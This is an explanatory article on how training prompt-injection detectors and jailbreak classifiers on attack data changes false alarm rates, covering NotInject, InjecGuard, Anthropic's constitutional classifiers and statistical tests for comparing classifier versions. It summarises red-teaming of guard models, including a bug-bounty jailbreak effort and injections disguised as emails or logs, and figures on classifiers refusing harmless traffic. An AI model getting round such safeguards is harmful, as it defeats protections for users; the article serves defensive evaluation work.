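NotInject tests for false alarms with 339 harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks. To choose the words, the researchers ranked every word by frequency in a set of harmless texts and again in a set of attacks, then looked for large differences between the two ranks. A word ranked 2,000th in the harmless texts and 50th in the attacks, for instance, would have a difference of 1,950. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks,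 leaving 113.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around these words, with equal numbers of sentences containing one, two and three of them. The researchers checked all the sentences by hand. The next table compares accuracy on NotInject with accuracy on harmless texts and attacks from other benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
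| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare the NotInject scores with 50%, the score for random guessing. This comparison isn't very useful, because every text in NotInject is harmless and a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scores close to 100% but misses most attacks.

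Trigger words also don't fully explain the false alarms from the three detectors at the top of the table. PromptGuard flagged 99% of the look-alikes, but it also flagged 73% of the other harmless texts, so its threshold was probably far too low for this data. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer case of over-defence, since it flagged 43% of the look-alikes but 14% of the other harmless texts.

InjecGuard is about 30 points more accurate than ProtectAIv2 on both attacks and harmless look-alikes, and almost equally accurate on the other harmless texts. A different threshold would be unlikely to produce that result, so InjecGuard appears to be better at telling harmless texts from attacks.

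### How 435 attacks made look-alikes worse

Li and Liu first trained their detector on public data, then noticed that some formats that attackers often use, such as emails, log files and spreadsheets, were rare in it. They had GPT-4o-mini write 435 injections in these formats and retrained. Later, they added 1,000 harmless texts full of words that the detector had wrongly learned to associate with attacks.

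| Training data | NotInject | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 injections | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With 1,000 harmless look-alikes | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| With both | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The detector flagged 37 more of the 339 look-alikes after the 435 injections were added, even though the injections made up only 0.6% of the training data. Its accuracy on the other harmless texts rose by almost three points, so anyone who checked only an ordinary benchmark would have concluded that the new attacks had reduced false alarms. Variation between training runs might account for part of the change, since the comparison gives only one figure for each version.

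To find words for the harmless look-alikes, the researchers ran every token (a word or a piece of one) in the detector's vocabulary through the detector by itself. A single token can't contain an attack, so any token it flagged was a false alarm. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences with one, two or three of these tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

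Retraining from scratch was important. Continuing to train the existing detector raised its accuracy on NotInject only from 64.3% to 68.1%. An existing method that discourages shortcuts without adding look-alikes raised accuracy on NotInject to 86.7% but lowered detection of attacks by 10 points, to 65.5%. Adding look-alikes gave about the same protection against false alarms without that loss.

Results on NotInject probably overstate the benefit, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the new training sentences, following the same kind of instructions. InjecGuard may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences. But adding the new training sentences also improved accuracy on the other harmless texts by 4.4 points, and the shared source is less able to explain that gain.

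InjecGuard still flagged about 14% of the harmless texts in the other benchmarks. If real traffic were similar, most companies could not use it to block requests automatically.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

Anthropic trains its guard models on synthetic texts based on a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. A language model writes requests and answers for each kind, and other programs translate, paraphrase or disguise them. Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten target questions.

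The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A redesigned version for the same subjects refused about 1.74%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, added 19 refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points (95% interval about 0.2 to 0.6).

None of this improvement can be credited to attack examples. The researchers expanded the list of harmless content, moved the thresholds, generated more data, disguised it in more ways and switched to a smaller language model. The third version also covered a narrower subject. The human attackers tested the prototype, and the researchers don't list their attacks among the sources of training data.

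The researchers found that including machine-written attacks improved the first two versions, but they left these attacks out of the third. In early experiments, many of the supposedly harmless examples from the attack-writing program were so close to the forbidden subjects that they made the labels noisier. Such examples help only if they are clearly harmless under the rules the classifier is meant to learn.

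In a separate experiment that better isolates the effect of harmless examples, Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic harmless texts but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless ones. They report that including the synthetic texts improved robustness to attack by over 40%.

Harmless training examples help a classifier catch attacks because of how developers set the threshold. Suppose developers allow a false positive rate of 0.5%. If harmless chemistry questions get high scores, the developers have to raise the threshold to stay within that limit, so they miss more attacks. Training on clearly harmless chemistry lowers the scores of those questions, so the developers can lower the threshold and catch more attacks with the same number of false alarms.

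The harmless texts covered everyday chemistry, ordinary requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to run a phishing scam. A chemical-weapons classifier should leave that last group to other safeguards. Removing any of these groups made the classifiers worse. In early tests, the researchers also reduced false alarms by finding harmless subjects that the current version refused too often, adding them to the constitution and retraining. This applies the attack-and-retrain loop to false alarms, with a language model writing the examples.

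### What changed between 0.38% and 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.38% figure with the 0.05% of traffic that their final system flagged. They also give figures for the designs in between, including their own version of the earlier design. A serious break here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| Design | Production traffic refused | Serious breaks per million attack attempts |
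|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that checks each answer together with its prompt | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A cheap classifier followed by a better one | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The system in the first row has the same basic design as the one with the 0.38% figure, but it refused only 0.073% of traffic. More than nine tenths of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came before any of the design changes in this table. The threshold probably explains much of that earlier drop, since the researchers set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The subjects had also changed, and the 0.38% figure counted additional refusals in a small sample of conversations.

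The first two designs both refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. Equal false alarm rates on public data are a good start, but they don't guarantee equal rates on a company's own traffic.

The final system also looks hardest to break, but this is based on only one serious break in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. If the two were equally hard to break, a difference at least this large in the final system's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

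The training data probably included some human attacks. For one comparison, the researchers tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had never used for training, which implies that they had trained on other attackers' work. They don't say how much of it they used or compare classifiers trained with and without it, so the 0.05% figure doesn't show whether those attacks raised or lowered refusals.

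### Keeping uncertain scores from becoming refusals

The final system begins with a linear probe, the very cheap guard model described earlier, which scores every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier checks the exchange too. The system then combines their log-odds:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

In a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the larger classifier checked. Most of the probe's false alarms therefore used some computing time but had no other effect.

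This suggests that developers could still use a classifier that flags too many harmless exchanges after training on attacks. They could use it to select exchanges for a second check, and use a classifier that performs better on ordinary traffic to determine which to refuse. Anthropic's system only partly separates these roles, because the probe's score still carries more than half of the weight in the final decision.

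Long answers also raise the risk of false alarms, because the guard model updates its score after each token. A harmless answer of 1,000 tokens gives it about 1,000 chances to stop the answer by mistake. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the log-odds over 16 tokens. If 15 of them have log-odds of −2 and one jumps to +8, the average is −1.4, a score of about 0.20. Without averaging, that one token would score above 0.99 and stop the answer at almost any threshold.

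The researchers also give more weight to the positions that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The weight is proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged log-odds, so a position at +2 counts about 400 times as much as one at −4. In a harmless answer, training therefore concentrates on the positions most likely to cause a refusal. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat in every case, the probe stopped more attacks with both techniques than with either one alone.

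### Who receives the false alarms

As with the injury classifier, a low average can hide concentrated false alarms, here among people whose work resembles the subject of the attacks. The chemical-weapons classifiers that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless-looking chemistry conversations in WildChat, about nine times as much. When Sharma and colleagues tested the same classifiers on exam questions, the false positive rate was 1.5% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26% on the much harder ones in GPQA.

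Larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms on these questions than smaller classifiers that were equally robust to attack. A small classifier may recognize that a question involves advanced chemistry without understanding enough to see that the question is harmless. Adding more attacks about advanced chemistry to its training data could increase these false alarms, but the overall refusal rate might hardly change because general traffic contains so few such questions.

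The choice of classifier can shift false alarms in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their larger classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat. The probe stopped almost as many attacks as the best larger classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

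## Testing whether ordinary performance has changed

Developers who want to know whether attack data has harmed their own classifier can run a better test than most published ones. They can use live data instead of old benchmarks, add a control arm, and compare classifiers at equal false positive rates. The main difficulty is the cost of measuring very rare misses.

### A fresh sample with reliable labels

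The test needs a random sample of texts that the classifier has handled recently. Developers should remove texts that also appear in the training data and keep only one text from each user or conversation, because texts from the same person are often similar. If every user instead contributes ten texts, and the errors on a user's texts have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is only about as informative as an independent sample half its size. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes tests for data clustered in this way.

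Developers then split the sample in two, using the first part to set thresholds and keeping the second for the final comparison. Nobody should use the second part to choose training settings, seeds or the amount of attack data.

Two people label each text without seeing its source or any classifier's score, and a third settles disagreements, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their ordinary snippets. A single label isn't reliable enough when harmful texts are rare. Suppose 2.4% of texts are harmful and a labeller wrongly marks one harmless text in 1,000 as harmful. Almost 4% of the texts marked harmful would then be harmless. A classifier that correctly let them through would appear to miss 4% of harmful texts, about 50 times the 0.08% measured for the injury classifier.

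The third person should review every disagreement between the labellers, not just the labels that contradict a classifier. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a classifier's precision was 95% when reviewers checked only the labels that contradicted it, and 90% after they checked all disagreements. That difference is only two of 40 items, but one-sided checking will always favour the classifier.

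### Three classifiers, each trained several times

The original classifier learns from the existing training data alone. The attack-trained classifier gets the same data plus the attack examples, and the control classifier gets the same data plus an equal number of newly labelled ordinary texts. The training is otherwise identical.

Comparing the attack-trained classifier with the original shows whether an update would leave users worse off. The control arm shows what the developers would have achieved by labelling the same number of ordinary texts instead. It differs from the control arm in the offensive-message project because a developer with a labelling budget will usually care more about how well labelling ordinary texts would have worked than about the effect of the attacking itself.

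Each kind of classifier needs several training runs with different random seeds. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, distinguish comparing two trained models from comparing two ways of training, where the variation between runs matters too. With k pairs of runs and n test texts, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

SE = √(σ_run²/k + σ_text²/n)

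where σ_run is the spread of the true difference from one pair of runs to the next and σ_text is the spread from one text to the next. If σ_run is one percentage point, eight pairs of runs leave a standard error of at least 0.35 points, however many texts the developers label.

Five runs are too few for a simple significance test. Even if the attack-trained classifier did worse in all five pairs, a sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, would give p = 0.063. Doing worse in six out of six pairs would give p = 0.031. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports its five-run comparisons without a test for this reason.

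### The deployed threshold and equal false positive rates

Developers should first compare the classifiers at the current threshold, because this shows what would happen if they replaced the old classifier and changed nothing else. They should then set each classifier's threshold so that all of them have the same false positive rate, and compare how much harm each one misses.

With 10,000 harmless texts, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is the score that 100 of them exceed. The true rate will probably lie between 0.8% and 1.2%. For a target of 0.1%, only ten texts exceed the threshold and the true rate could be from 0.05% to 0.18%, so strict thresholds need a much larger sample.

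Suppose the original classifier has a false positive rate of 1.5% and misses 20% of harmful texts. At the same threshold, the attack-trained classifier has a false positive rate of 3.6% and misses 14%. The developers raise its threshold until its false positive rate is also 1.5%. If it then misses 20%, training has only raised its scores. If it misses 26%, it has become worse at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones.

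| Result for the attack-trained classifier | Likely explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms at the deployed threshold, but no more misses at equal false positive rates | Scores rose and the ranking held | Raise the threshold or correct the scores for the base rate |
| More misses than the original at equal false positive rates, while the control arm holds steady | The attack data worsened the ranking | Add harmless look-alikes or ordinary texts, give attacks less weight, or use a larger model |
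| More misses at equal false positive rates, and the control arm has them too | Something about the retraining or the new labels | Check the training settings and labelling rules |
| New false alarms fall mostly on borderline texts | The attack data follow a stricter labelling rule | Choose one rule and relabel the other source |
| Good results on new attacks by the same writers, poor results on attacks by others | The classifier learned marks of the attack data | Recruit new writers and add harmless texts in the old writers' style |

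Several of these can happen together, and some need a further check. Developers can test for a stricter labelling rule by mixing the new false alarms with other borderline texts and asking people to label them all under the rules for attack data. If those people call most of the new false alarms harmful, the classifier has learned the rules it was trained on.

Developers should also run the earlier checks for learned marks, which may not show up in ordinary performance at all.

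Comparing the classifiers at several false positive rates is also useful, because one can miss less harm than another at 1% but more at 0.1%. The better choice then depends on the false positive rate the product can tolerate.

### How many texts the comparison needs

Before collecting data, developers should decide what size of change they want to detect. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance: if the change is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no change, it has a 5% chance of reporting one. When each classifier gets its own sample, the number of texts per classifier is

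n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average.

Developers need about 850 harmless texts per classifier to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 1.4% to 3.5%, which is about as large as the rise in the offensive-message project. They need about 29,000 harmful texts to detect a doubling of the false negative rate from 0.08% to 0.16%. If 2.4% of ordinary texts are harmful, they would have to label 1.2 million texts to find that many, 12 times as many as in the injury experiment.

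They can reduce this number by running both classifiers on the same texts. McNemar's test then uses only the texts that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If the original alone is wrong on b texts and the attack-trained classifier alone is wrong on c, the test statistic is

χ² = (c − b)²/(b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose both classifiers wrongly flag 120 of 10,000 harmless texts, the original alone flags another 30, and the attack-trained classifier alone flags another 60. Their false positive rates are 1.5% and 1.8%. McNemar's statistic is 30²/90 = 10, which gives p = 0.002. If the same two rates had come from separate samples of 10,000 texts, p would be 0.10.

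The saving depends on how many errors the classifiers share, as the next table shows for the two changes above.

| Change to detect | Separate texts for each classifier | Same texts, half of the original's errors shared | Same texts, all of the original's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, 0.08% to 0.16% | 29,400 harmful | 19,600 harmful | 9,800 harmful |
| False positive rate, 1.4% to 3.5% | 850 harmless | 620 harmless | 370 harmless |

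The baseline and tool-assisted injury classifiers each missed two snippets, including one that both missed, so they plausibly share half their misses. With that overlap and a base rate of 2.4%, detecting a doubling in the rate of missed harm would take about 820,000 ordinary texts. If the classifiers' errors were unrelated, testing both on the same texts would not reduce the number needed.

When two classifiers disagree on only a few texts, the choice between versions of McNemar's test matters. Suppose the first classifier misses seven texts that the second catches, and the second misses one that the first catches. The exact conditional test gives p = 0.070. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives p = 0.039. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional test has considerably less power than the mid-p version.

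### Labelling only the informative texts

Developers can label even fewer texts by skipping those on which the two classifiers agree, since these don't affect the difference between their error counts. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a procedure for checking model updates this way. Both models score a stream of unlabelled data, and people label only a sample of the texts on which the models disagree. In replayed updates that needed labels, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled randomly chosen texts. If two safety classifiers disagree on 2% of 820,000 texts, people have to label at most 16,400 of them.

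When nearly all ordinary texts are harmless, a low disagreement rate between the classifiers can rule out a large change in the false positive rate without any labels. If they disagree on 0.3% of the texts, the false positive rate can't have changed by more than about 0.3 percentage points. But the false negative rate could still have changed a lot, because so few texts are harmful. If 0.7% are harmful, the disagreements could include three sevenths of them, so the false negative rate could have changed by as much as 43 points.

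Labels on disagreements alone aren't enough to compare F1 either, which is the subject of *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026). Suppose a sample contains 240 harmful texts. The original classifier flags 200 texts, and the new one flags the same 200 plus 100 more, 40 of them harmful. If all the shared 200 are harmful, F1 falls from 91% to 89%. If only half are, F1 rises from 45% to 52%. The two error rates are easier to compare because developers need only the labels on disagreements and an estimate of the base rate.

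To measure how much harm both classifiers miss, people have to label texts that both let through. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends grouping such texts by classifier score and labelling a random sample from each group. Poor scores make this method less efficient but don't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels.

Suppose both classifiers let through a million texts, and that 5% of the 10,000 highest-scoring texts and 0.01% of the other 990,000 are harmful, which makes 599 missed texts in all. Labelling a random 10,000 texts would estimate this number with a standard error of 245. Labelling 1,800 high-scoring texts and 8,200 others would reduce the standard error to 121, about what 41,000 random labels would give. In the estimate, each harmful text found in the high-scoring sample would count as 5.6 texts, and each one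 found in the other sample would count as 121.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also tests methods that choose higher-scoring texts more often. With 500 labels, the error measure was 8 to 12 times lower than with random sampling.

These methods help least with texts that a classifier confidently misjudges as harmless. In the example, people would expect to find less than one harmful text among the 8,200 with low scores. If they found none, about 360 could still remain among the 990,000. Attackers look for this kind of mistake, so developers should always label some low-scoring texts at random.

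### No significant difference and no important harm

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, notes that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. The injury experiment was too small in this way, because each classifier had only two or three misses.

Tests can miss larger effects too. Card and colleagues consider two classifiers that differ by two percentage points in accuracy and agree on 90% of texts. A test with 500 texts would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, and in those cases the measured difference would typically be 1.9 times the true one. A test with 2,000 texts would detect the difference nearly 80% of the time.

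Developers should instead decide how much harm they would accept and test whether the data rule out anything worse. This is a non-inferiority test, and the largest acceptable harm is called the margin. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies below the margin, the new classifier passes.

In the example with 10,000 harmless texts, the false positive rate rose by 0.30 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.49. The attack-trained classifier passes with a margin of 0.5 points, although it is significantly worse than the original. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), which explains such tests in medicine, describes this combination as one of five possible outcomes. If the same rates had come from separate samples, the interval would run from −0.05 to 0.65. The difference would not be significant, but the classifier would fail because the increase could exceed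 0.5 points.

Evaluators have to choose the margin based on the product's needs, before anyone sees the results. *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends using the smallest difference that would matter to doctors and patients. For a chatbot that receives ten million harmless requests a day, a margin of 0.5 percentage points would allow 50,000 more wrongful refusals, while 0.01 points would allow 1,000. Missed harm needs its own margin, and a classifier should have to pass both tests.

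If both classifiers really have a false negative rate of 0.08% and share half of their misses, ruling out a doubling of that rate with 80% power takes about 9,800 harmful texts. Finding that many takes about 410,000 ordinary texts if 2.4% of them are harmful. The usual formulas are rough when each classifier is expected to miss only about eight texts, so developers should check the sample size by simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend.

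A careless test is easier to pass. Schumi and Wittes describe a trial that accidentally mixes its two groups of patients, which hides any real difference between the treatments. Random labelling errors or a sample full of easy texts can hide a difference between classifiers in the same way. Developers can check for this by including a classifier they know is worse, such as the original with its threshold lowered until its false positive rate has risen by twice the margin, and the test can't be trusted if this classifier passes.

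Small losses can also add up. If a developer allows a 0.5-point increase in each of five rounds and always compares the new classifier with the previous one, the false positive rate could rise by 2.5 points without any round failing the test. Schumi and Wittes call the medical version of this "biocreep". Comparing every version with both its predecessor and the original avoids the problem.

Developers should decide how many texts to label before they start. If they keep labelling until the result is significant, they will eventually find a difference even where none exists. Balachandran's procedure allows repeated checks by using wider intervals that remain valid whenever the developer stops.

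### Harmless texts that mention identity

A classifier can pass a test of average performance and still become much worse for some people. Suppose 1% of harmless texts mention someone's religion, nationality or sexual orientation, and the false positive rate on these texts rises from 5% to 15%. If nothing else changes, the overall false positive rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1.5% to 1.6%.

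Detecting that overall change would take about 240,000 harmless texts per classifier, while detecting the change within the group would take about 140. Developers can find these texts by searching ordinary data with a list of identity terms, then labelling a random sample of the matches. A random sample of all the data would need about 14,000 harmless texts to include 140 from the group.

Word lists miss indirect mentions, so developers should also write some plain sentences about people's identities and report the results on them separately. A few dozen such sentences would have exposed the emoji project's false alarms on identity statements.

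Testing many groups also raises the risk of a false positive. If nothing has changed in any of 20 groups, there is still a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

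### Ordinary data that keep changing

A classifier that passes today may fail next year, because people write about new subjects and use words differently. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, set out to measure how well the effects of adversarial training last when hate speech classifiers are used on new data. They generated their attacks with a program called TextAttack, which replaced important words in tweets with words of similar meaning until the classifier made a mistake.

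Their BERT classifier correctly classified 92.6% of a set of tweets about irony, but 12.7% when the program attacked it. After training on attacks made from those tweets, its accuracy was 78.4%. On attacked tweets from two other datasets, one of hate speech and one of offensive language, it scored 21.7% and 16.7%, up from 13.4% and 8.0% before the training.

Most of the resistance the classifier gained on one dataset didn't carry over to the others. Omar and Mohaisen interpret this as a sign that adversarial training loses its value over time, but their datasets differ in subject and the comparison doesn't follow data over time. They also report accuracy on unaltered tweets only for the original classifiers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether human-written or machine-generated attack data makes performance on ordinary data decline faster.

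Developers can check for changes over time by keeping the original, attack-trained and control classifiers unchanged and running all three on a new ordinary sample each month. Suppose the original classifier's false positive rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5% over a year. If the attack-trained classifier's rate rises by the same amount, from 1.6% to 2.6%, the ordinary data have probably changed in a way that affects both, and training on recent texts should help. If the attack-trained classifier's rate instead rises to 4%, it may have learned from the attack data to flag a phrase that was rare in ordinary use but has since become common.

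New samples also prevent developers from gradually fitting their classifiers to one test set. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) calculates how large a test set must be to check 32 successive versions of a model to within one percentage point of accuracy. When each version's predictions differ from the previous version's on less than 10% of the data, developers need 29,000 labelled examples if they don't use the results to guide later versions, and 67,000 if they do.
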